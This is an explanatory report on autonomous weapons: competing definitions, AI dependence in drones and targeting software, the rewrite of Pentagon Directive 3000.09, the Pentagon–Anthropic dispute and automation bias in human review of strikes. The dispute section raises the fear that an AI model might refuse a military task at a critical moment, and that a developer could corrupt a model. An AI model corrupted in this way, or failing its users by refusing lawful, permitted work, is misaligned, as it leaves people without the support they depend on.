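# AI Dependence and Autonomy in Weapons Systems, and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

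## What makes a weapon autonomous, and what makes it dependent on AI?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Engaging a target means using force against it, whether by firing at it or by flying into it and exploding. Armed forces have long had such weapons, including sea mines and the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

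Artificial intelligence (AI) is distinct from autonomy. Military interest in AI today is mostly in machine learning, a family of methods by which software learns its behaviour from patterns in data instead of following rules written by programmers. Armed forces use it to search surveillance video, recommend targets and keep drones on course when the radio link fails. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) notes that not all military drones are autonomous weapons, and not all autonomous weapons use AI. A US defence official made much the same point in Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), but expected AI's role to grow.

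People often bring up nuclear weapons when they discuss autonomy and AI. Some use nuclear history as an analogy for military AI. Others worry about automation and AI inside nuclear forces. These are different subjects, although they share much of their vocabulary.

### From finding a target to checking the result

Soldiers use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists four steps (observation, orientation, decision and action), but a six-step version makes it easier to see where machines are involved.

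A brigade that wants to destroy an enemy howitzer must first find it, perhaps with a drone's camera or a radar that traces shells back to where they were fired. Software can search the video for anything shaped like a vehicle, and it can cover far more screens than a crew could watch. The next step is to identify the shape, which may be a howitzer, a tractor or a wooden decoy. A program can do this by comparing its outline, heat or radar return with a profile. Because the howitzer may drive off in the meantime, a person or a machine must track it, and radars have tracked targets automatically for decades. Selecting means choosing the howitzer as the target to attack. Engaging means releasing the weapon and guiding it to the target, and a homing missile automates the end of that step. Finally, the brigade assesses the damage, and software can compare pictures from before and after. If the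 howitzer has survived, the process starts again.

Machines can do some or all of the work at each of these steps, but selecting and engaging targets matter far more than the other steps in determining whether a weapon is autonomous. A drone that finds its own way across a country to coordinates a person chose has automated only its navigation. According to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the US military's LUCAS attack drone, which it used against Iran in February 2026, navigates autonomously towards a target and detonates on impact. The commentary presents LUCAS as an example of the challenge that autonomous weapons pose, but that description alone would not make it an autonomous weapon.

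Identifying and selecting targets are less distinct than the list suggests. If software sorts through four hundred vehicles and shows an officer three that it has labeled "howitzer", the officer selects the target, but only from the three the software chose. This mostly counts as human selection under the definitions.

### The American categories

The most influential official definitions are in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, which sets out three categories. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive.

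- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operators can step in and stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. It is a subtype of the autonomous kind.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

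A semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets it engages. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

The classification then depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". The department means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against six particular tanks on a ridge, and autonomous if the officer sends it to hunt for any tank of that model in the valley.

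The label affects how the Pentagon reviews a weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some operator-supervised ones, mainly those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden missile barrages. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Every weapon it does cover, including those exempt from review, must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the department has deliberately left open.

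Outside the Pentagon, people more often speak of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one. The match is inexact. The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and a soldier who fires a homing missile at a chosen tank and then takes cover is neither in nor on the loop by the time it hits. The missile is still semi-autonomous because the soldier selected the tank.

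The American wording is also ambiguous. An autonomous weapon is one that *can* select targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets but is meant to engage only those chosen by an operator fits both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the US company Anduril has marketed as having an operator on the loop. It can carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. That practice makes it semi-autonomous under Pentagon rules, which base the exemption from senior review on how a weapon is meant to function.

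### Wider and narrower definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons more broadly. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines them as weapons that, once a person has activated them, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The weapon strikes when information from a sensor (heat, movement, weight, a radar signal) matches a general target profile, which does not require AI. The ICRC therefore includes mines, which the Pentagon's directive leaves out, as well as ships' close-in guns and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in locking on to a target already chosen. The ICRC is concerned that the user does not know who or what the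 weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

China would ban a much narrower class of weapons. Its paper proposes banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have all five of these traits: they are lethal; no human intervenes at any point in the task; nobody can stop them once they have started; they kill regardless of conditions and targets; and they learn by themselves, gaining abilities beyond what people expect. Weapons that people can suspend at any time are "acceptable", however autonomous, and each country would design its own regulations for them. Few armies would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that killed indiscriminately, so this ban would affect almost no weapons now being developed.

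Britain's defence ministry used an even stricter definition in 2011, which *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* discusses. The ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction".

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the early 1990s, is autonomous under some definitions but not others. A crew launches it towards an area, where it detects a working radar and dives into it. Under the ICRC's definition it is almost certainly autonomous, because a radar signal and a stored profile trigger the strike, and the crew cannot know which radar will be switched on. It is arguably autonomous under Directive 3000.09 too, because "enemy radars" is a class of targets and not a specific group. If the crew had already located one battery and sent the Harpy against it, with no other radar within reach, they could defend calling it semi-autonomous.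 It does not meet China's test for an unacceptable weapon, since it attacks only radars and does not learn during its flight. It also falls well short of the old British definition, because it cannot understand intent.

Government experts meeting in Geneva have worked on a common wording but have disagreed even over single words. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, records that the chair restored "identify" alongside "select and engage". Some feared this would narrow the definition, since each added verb is another thing a weapon must do alone to qualify. In September 2026 the chair also told delegates, according to a UN transcript, that the group's working characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. On that reading, the Altius could be autonomous under the Geneva characterisation but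 semi-autonomous under the US definition.

None of these definitions is simply mistaken. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) found that the official definitions stress different aspects of the weapons and so lead to different ways of handling the ethical and legal problems. When a government announces that it has no autonomous weapons, it helps to look up how that government defines them.

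### Written rules and learned behaviour

A ship's defensive gun can run on old-fashioned software. Its rules might tell it to fire if an object is closing on the ship, is moving above a set speed and sends no friendly code, and otherwise to hold fire. *Disruption Anticipated* (2018), from the London think tank Chatham House, calls this kind of if–then–else system automated. The same input always gives the same output unless something breaks. Engineers can read the rules, list the combinations of conditions and test either side of each threshold. This does not make the gun safe, because a friendly aircraft diving towards the ship with a broken transponder would meet all three conditions. However, someone reading the rules beforehand could foresee that failure.

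Nobody has written good rules of this kind for telling a howitzer from a tractor in a photograph. Engineers instead collect images, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts a model's numerical settings, often many millions of them, until its answers match the labels. The finished model gives a new image a score, such as 0.93 for "howitzer", and the engineers decide what score is high enough. What the model has learned is stored in its settings, which no one can read as rules. It may have learned to recognize the gun barrel, but it may equally have learned to recognize the muddy fields in most of the howitzer photographs. It would then do well on test photographs from the same fields but could fail on photographs taken elsewhere.

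So an error rate of 1% on 10,000 test images applies only to similar images. The model may do worse in snow, with a new camera, or on a howitzer under netting, and in war the enemy has every reason to create unfamiliar conditions. A 2017 Chatham House chapter described such algorithms as brittle, with no guarantee that they would recognise a situation even slightly different from those they had encountered. The chapter's recognition rates are long out of date, but its point about unfamiliar data has held up better. Training on more and better data widens the range of situations a model can recognise, but that range still has limits, and engineers often cannot tell where they are.

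That chapter uses "autonomous" for any system that reasons by probabilities and may respond differently to the same input. Under that definition, the Harpy is merely automated. The emphasis on chance is a little misleading, because an image model with fixed settings will normally give the same photograph the same score every time. The problem is that no one can say in advance what score it will give a slightly different photograph.

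A weapon whose software kept learning after launch would be worse, since its behaviour could change after the attack had begun. The ICRC thinks such a weapon would probably be indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. Engineers can prevent this learning by freezing the model before use, but unfamiliar inputs would still be a problem.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 partly answers this by requiring realistic tests against an adversary who adapts, new tests after software changes, continued monitoring, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the system on new data. Practice is less consistent. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report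 shows* (2026) says that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and that officials on six reported that their teams had identified risks in operational use. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but monitoring after deployment is how anyone would notice that conditions no longer matched the data the software learned from.

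### What stops working without the AI?

AI dependence is how far a weapon, or the people using it, would lose the ability to do the task without the weapon's machine-learned parts. One way to test this is to remove those parts, leave everything else unchanged, and see what stops working.

A weapon like the Harpy is fully autonomous on most definitions, but its AI dependence is probably about zero. It matches radar signals to a stored profile, which does not need machine learning.

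In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones against Russian airfields in an operation it called Spiderweb. Operators selected the final targets on their screens, according to Just Security, but each drone also carried AI that could correct its flight path after it lost the radio signal and pick out targets by computer vision. Without the AI, a pilot with a good radio link could presumably still fly the drone into an aircraft by eye, but if the Russians were jamming that link, the drone would be lost. The drone's dependence on AI is modest with a good link and nearly total under jamming, so the test of removing the AI only works for a specified task and set of conditions. It also helps to specify the time allowed, because a unit that fails on the day it loses its software may have relearned the old method three months later.

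People use "dependence on AI" for at least three things, and the removal test separates them.

The weapon itself may depend on learned parts, as the jammed drone does.

The person who decides may depend on AI even when the weapon contains none. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or recommends information, targets or actions for that person. An artillery headquarters that could work up ten targets a day by hand might approve a hundred a day from a list that such a system produces. Without the software, its guns would still fire, but it would be back to ten targets a day, or fewer if the analysts who knew the manual method had left. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system does not cover decision-support systems, so this headquarters could depend heavily on AI without having any autonomous weapons.

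Lastly, an armed force may depend on a supplier. A company or foreign government outside the chain of command may actually be able to remove the AI, by refusing an update, changing a model or forbidding a use. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and by October it was asking a full federal appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). An army that trained its own models would avoid this kind of dependence, but its drones and headquarters might still rely on AI just as heavily.

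### A few nuclear terms

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation so destructive that the attack would not be worth it. The threat is credible only if some of the weapons would survive an enemy's first strike, so nuclear states seek a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the classic way to provide it because they are hard to find at sea. Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state learns of an attack, orders a launch and releases its weapons. It resembles a kill chain, running from satellites and radars to a missile crew, and automation can enter at any point. The term "AI in nuclear command and control" therefore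 covers programs as different as one that sorts radar returns for a duty officer and one that could order a launch.

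## Does more reliance on AI make a weapon more autonomous?

More reliance on AI does not by itself make a weapon more autonomous. A weapon can choose its own targets without machine learning, and an army can rely on machine learning for most of its targeting while people still choose every target. But in practice, reliance on AI makes autonomy easier and more tempting. Once a drone carries software that can recognise a truck, jamming and a shortage of pilots give its users reasons to let the software choose which truck to hit.

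### Two separate scales

The table rates seven systems on autonomy and on AI dependence. The ratings are rough, and some would change with the mission.

| System | How it comes to strike a target | Autonomy | AI dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 "Fido" torpedo (US, 1943) | Steers towards propeller noise | High | None |
| Harpy loitering munition (Israel, early 1990s) | Dives into a working radar in its search area | High | Probably none |
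| Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode (US, 1980) | Fires at incoming missiles and aircraft | High, with an operator watching | Little or none |
| Remotely piloted drone | A pilot steers it into the target by video | Low | Low |
| Spiderweb drone (Ukraine, 2025) | An operator selects the target, and onboard AI can finish the flight | Low | Modest with a good radio link, high under jamming |
| Maven Smart System (US) | Software finds and suggests targets, and people decide | Low | High |
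| V2U drone (Russia, 2025) | Onboard AI reportedly finds, selects and strikes | Reportedly high | Reportedly high |

The Mark 24 was a torpedo that the US Navy called a mine to hide what it was. An aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived, and it circled underwater until it picked up propeller noise, then steered towards the sound. The aircrew usually had one submarine in mind, so a Pentagon lawyer today might call the weapon semi-autonomous, but it would have chased any other submarine that was loud enough.

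An operator can change how autonomous the Phalanx is during a fight. According to Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the operator normally controls the gun directly. If more missiles or aircraft approach than a person can track, the operator can switch on an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. Horowitz, who oversaw AI weapons policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, counts the decision to switch modes as human judgment over the use of force.

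The torpedo, the Harpy and the Phalanx can work without machine learning because their targets are easy to distinguish. A submarine's propellers are loud, an active radar transmits on a known band, and few things other than missiles fly at a warship at missile speed. The Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, but its operators set the search area and the range of radio frequencies beforehand. For that reason CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, describes the Harpy as automated and its behaviour as predictable.

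Howitzers and trucks do not stand out in this way. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well on it. This makes enemy ships and planes plausible targets, and an autonomous tank one of the hardest things to build. Machine learning therefore matters most on land. A torpedo can be autonomous without it, but a drone that hunts vehicles across farmland hardly could be, unless its users accepted the risk of hitting tractors.

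A military can depend heavily on AI that has little autonomy. Maven is the US military's main targeting software, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made it a formal, long-term Pentagon program, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Its autonomy is low because people still decide what to strike, but a headquarters that had organised its work around Maven would be much slower without it.

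The V2U is harder to classify because its full autonomy has so far been reported but not confirmed. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Just Security cites reports that it can use AI to perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. CSIS is inconsistent, first stating that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on board a weapon, though the V2U comes closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

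The best-known disputed case comes from a 2021 UN panel report, which said that Libyan government forces may have used a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack the retreating troops of the warlord Khalifa Haftar without a data link between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but CEPA points out that the panel offered no evidence that it was in autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, says the drone identifies and tracks targets by computer vision but needs an operator to engage them, and an engineer who worked on it told CEPA the same. Both have an interest in saying so, but the claim that the drone attacked autonomously remains unproven.

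In cases like these, investigators may not be able to tell from the wreckage whether the operator or the drone chose the target. The debris can be the same either way, and the software on board shows what the drone was capable of but not whether it used that capability in the attack.

### How reliance turns into autonomy

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link. The pilot watches the video and steers, and if a jammer, a hill or sheer distance cuts the link, the drone usually falls or drifts off course. AI offers a way around this, but each improvement can hand the software a little more of the choice:

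1. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the final dive even if the link fails. This is terminal guidance. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had it. The pilot has selected the target, so the weapon is semi-autonomous.
2. The enemy moves its jammers forward, and the link now fails before the pilot can see the vehicle. The crew knows roughly where the vehicle is from an earlier flight, so it gives the drone a location and a description, and the drone has to find the vehicle.
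3. The target has moved. Just Security imagines a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones could search for single tanks nearby, but nobody can be sure that those tanks belonged to the formation the brigade chose.
4. The crew stops naming formations and sends the drones to hit any tank in the valley. The weapon is now autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

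The steps differ in how much the crew has decided before the link is lost, though the recognition software could be much the same at each one. Nobody has to choose "autonomy" as such at any step. Horowitz gives lost communications as a main reason for the United States to want autonomous weapons, since its forces may have to fight in the Pacific without reliable links.

Jamming does not have to lead to this outcome. Both armies in Ukraine control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect, and CEPA mentions radio links that resist jamming at short range. An army can also accept that some drones will miss.

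The need for speed is a separate and older reason to make weapons autonomous. When a missile will reach a ship in seconds, waiting for a person to approve each shot may mean losing the ship, which is why navies accepted automatic guns decades before machine learning became a concern. This reason is strongest for defence against missiles. It is weaker for attack, because a crew hunting a parked howitzer can usually take a minute to check the target again, but it gets stronger if the howitzer's crew is also hunting them with its own drones.

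Crews are also in short supply. CSIS describes a typical strike mission in Ukraine, on either side, as needing a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer to prepare the explosives and a commander to approve the attack. In total, it takes three to six people for one first-person-view drone (a small drone whose pilot sees through its camera) to hit one target. At that rate, a hundred drones in the air at once would need 300 to 600 people, although crews could share some of the jobs. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. CSIS sees software as the only solution, with people first moving to remote stations and eventually supervising strikes instead of approving them. Anduril, which makes the Altius, already advertises teams of drones under a single operator.

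The numbers from the war show how much armies now rely on drones:

- Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, by CSIS's estimate.
- They cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to estimates in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report.
- In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, or nearly 24 drones for every missile.

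These figures do not measure autonomy, or even the use of AI. If a typical strike still takes three to six people, a person chooses the target for most of those drones. CSIS says that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance have become routine in Ukraine. This is evidence that dependence on AI is growing while people still select the targets. In Operation Spiderweb, too, operators had selected the targets, although onboard AI could take over if a drone lost its signal deep inside Russia.

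Whether the software hits more often than a pilot depends on the radio link between the pilot and the drone. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* (March 2026) discusses the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone that companies led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt have supplied to Ukraine. A person selects the target, and the drone can do the rest. Transformer reports that such drones were still less accurate than skilled pilots, but gives no hit rates. That is a good reason to keep the pilot when the signal is clear. Under heavy jamming, the software may do better, because a pilot who has lost the video feed will probably miss.

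Battery capacity also limits autonomy. Onboard computing uses power and adds weight, as CEPA notes, so a small drone that does more of its own processing may have a shorter range or carry a smaller explosive charge. Cheaper and more efficient chips should reduce this problem over time.

### Weapons that could do more than their users allow

Despite the pressures above, some weapons are less autonomous than engineers could make them. The Altius can coordinate with other drones in a hunting group, but an operator reportedly still has the final say on each target. With the early Switchblade 600, a person did most of the flying and gave up control only at the final dive. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether its users choose to let it act alone, and the Phalanx's switch supports that conclusion.

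How much autonomy armies allow a weapon depends partly on the engineering. They limit it partly because they worry about hacking, strange interactions with the surroundings and strikes on the wrong target. Better software weakens some of these reasons, while jamming and crew shortages remain reasons to allow more autonomy. If only a rule keeps a drone semi-autonomous, a new rule can change that in a day, with no new hardware for anyone to notice.

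Just Security interprets Directive 3000.09 to mean that the US military does not currently authorise the use of any offensive fully autonomous weapon, although it has found no official statement either way. Horowitz, whose office rewrote the directive in 2023, says that it prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop. These readings are compatible, because the senior officials who review such weapons may have approved none so far but could still approve one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, so the public might not hear of an approval.

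### Is targeting software a weapon?

Suppose a headquarters has fifty simple drones, each of which can only fly to coordinates and explode. A program there analyzes video, finds fifty vehicles, assigns a drone to each and orders the launch. Someone who inspected one drone would find that only its navigation is autonomous, but the drones and the program together have selected and engaged fifty targets without an operator.

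CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition to cover this case explicitly. Its proposal would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent sits inside a munition or runs as software that commands munitions. CSIS argues that this follows from the directive's existing test, which is based on what a system does rather than what it is made of, but that people still apply the test to the munition itself.

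Ukraine's Delta system began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now also provides live video with AI analysis, identifies friendly and enemy forces, helps keep drones out of each other's way, and connects a force that uses around 400 types of drone. People still make the decisions, but CSIS expects software of this kind to select and engage targets without an operator soon.

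The basic point seems right for the fifty drones, since moving a computer from the drone to a tent does not seem like a reason to change the review. But the proposal is too broad. CSIS goes on to say that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which is far broader than its own definition. It could include a program that sorts surveillance video for analysts, or one that plans routes for ammunition trucks. If many of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects needed two rounds of senior approval, the reviews would either take years or become a formality. It would also be unclear when to repeat the review for software that changes every few weeks.

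The Just Security article, which is not a reply to CSIS, recommends updating the definitions without overhauling them. It recommends that the Pentagon explain how tightly a "specific target group" must be bounded and where AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions fit in the definitions. It also accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of platforms rather than in any single weapon, so its position is closer to that of CSIS than the two titles suggest.

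Horowitz argued in 2025 that the rules should focus instead on the accountable person who authorises force before a weapon is deployed. He also complained that belief in restrictions that do not exist already discourages useful work on autonomy. A very broad definition of autonomy could discourage that work further.

Even the narrow version of the CSIS proposal would not cover Maven as it is used today, because a person decides on each strike. It would apply if strikes no longer required that decision.

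### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum generally favors speed, directing agencies to accelerate their adoption of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not specify whether the senior review of autonomous weapons should stay. The Pentagon could write a looser or stricter directive and claim to have followed the memorandum.

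A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with six questions. His main concern was that a rushed update could weaken testing and human judgment and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He also worried about losing the bases and flight paths in other countries that American forces depend on. A host government might withdraw access if an autonomous weapon killed its citizens, so an enemy could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group buying its drones had any staff working on civilian harm.

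The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, the January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be the latest one public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it.

The office that helps teams follow the Pentagon's existing guidelines on responsible AI is also understaffed. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026, according to KJZZ's report on the government audit of ten AI projects. Officials on four of the ten projects said their requirements did not align with the guidelines. Those guidelines come from a memo and are not binding, which makes the directive more important.

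The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use many more drones. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command on his own authority if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate must confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has drafted a similar command with narrower powers. But in early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM,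 As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled difficulties.

"Autonomous" is used loosely in that name. The command's approved mission refers to cheap unmanned capabilities in large numbers, many of which could be remotely piloted drones. The Pentagon's existing drone group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. A force that buys drones on that scale will face the crew shortage that Ukraine and Russia already have.

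### Dependence on one supplier

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but soon became about who could withdraw the AI. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first major AI developer to agree to work on classified US military networks, with help from Amazon's secure cloud and the defence software company Palantir. The military came to use Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026).

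After American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic describes the question as routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took it as a warning that the software might go down, or refuse a task because of a built-in restriction, during the next raid. He told Hegseth about his concern, and recalled the leadership's alarm at being "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative".

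The two sides also disagree about a conversation between Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in which Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help stop missiles heading for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) dates the conversation to early December 2025, while *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* (2026), a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates it to January. According to the officials, Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft of its contract terms had allowed missile defence. Neither report cites a recording or transcript, so his actual answer remains unknown. Nobody seems to dispute that calling a supplier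 would be useless in the few minutes before a missile lands.

Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them and that proper safeguards did not exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

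The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Its spokesman said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, so the dispute was over who would decide in future. Michael argued that the government should have the final say over how the military uses a technology, and that a company's restrictions could fail troops at a critical moment. He also feared that a rogue developer could corrupt a model.

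When talks failed at the end of February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, which stops contractors from using its products in military work. The length of the phase-out roughly indicates how much the military depended on Anthropic. It kept using Claude in the war with Iran even after its leaders had called the company a danger. Amodei thought it was contradictory to threaten Anthropic as a security risk while also threatening to compel its help because Claude was essential. He may have a point legally, but the two threats are compatible in practice, because losing a supplier is most dangerous when nobody can replace it.

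The courts have split over the government's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, partly because the government used two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's view, the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude gave the Pentagon enough reason to fear that Claude might not perform when needed. The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not treat a contractor's open and honest restrictions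 as this kind of risk (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court still found that the company had influence, because it trains the model and could in theory send updates. A buyer who keeps a copy of a model can run it without the supplier's help, but still depends on the supplier for the next version.

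On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the court to refuse on 18 November. The designation upheld in Washington remains in force for now.

The White House has tried to prevent a repeat with NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on. Michael wants several suppliers on the same terms. That would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, but it would probably increase its overall dependence on AI, since it would have less reason to maintain older methods.

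It would also weaken suppliers as a check on autonomy. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break with Anthropic, and says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons. Its models run only in data centres, not on weapons. OpenAI presents this as a safeguard, since a weapon that must survive jamming cannot rely on a distant computer. Transformer reports critics' reply that a model in a data centre can still handle most of the steps before a strike, while a small vision model on the drone completes it. OpenAI also promises a human in the loop where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The scope of that promise depends on Directive 3000.09, which, as Horowitz points out, contains no such requirement.

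## Do people stay in control when they rely on AI advice?

Even if every directive and contract required a person to approve each strike, that person might decide very little. An officer with twenty seconds who sees only what the software shows can reject a target but has hardly any basis for doing so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In the Texas National Security Review interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz gives the example of an algorithm that is right 80% of the time but that users treat as if it were right 90% or 95% of the time. The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice that is better than their own judgment. Writers on military AI worry mostly about automation bias, but recent experiments with soldiers and cadets have found less of it than expected.

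### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong, such as farm trucks, abandoned buildings or a man who shares a militant's name. A reviewer who catches 20% of the errors lets 80 through, and one who catches 90% lets 10 through. If both reviewers approve all 900 correct targets, about 8% of the targets the first one approves are wrong, compared with about 1% for the second and 10% with no review. In both reviewers' cases, the records will show that a human approved every strike.

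These numbers are invented, but they show why the catch rate matters more than whether a human is present. The most obvious influence on the catch rate is the time spent on each target. One person can finish the list in under six hours at 20 seconds per target, but would need 500 hours, or about 62 eight-hour shifts, at half an hour per target. A commander who wants the slower review must find more staff or accept fewer strikes, and armies buy targeting software partly to avoid that choice.

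For some errors, independent information matters more than time. If the software marks a building as a barracks because its map is years out of date, an extra hour will not help a reviewer who is looking at the same map, but a recent photograph might settle the question in a minute. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem it calls the triage trap. The software narrows the options before the commander sees any of them, so even a careful reviewer of the 1,000 proposals has no way to notice what it left out. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the software recommends.

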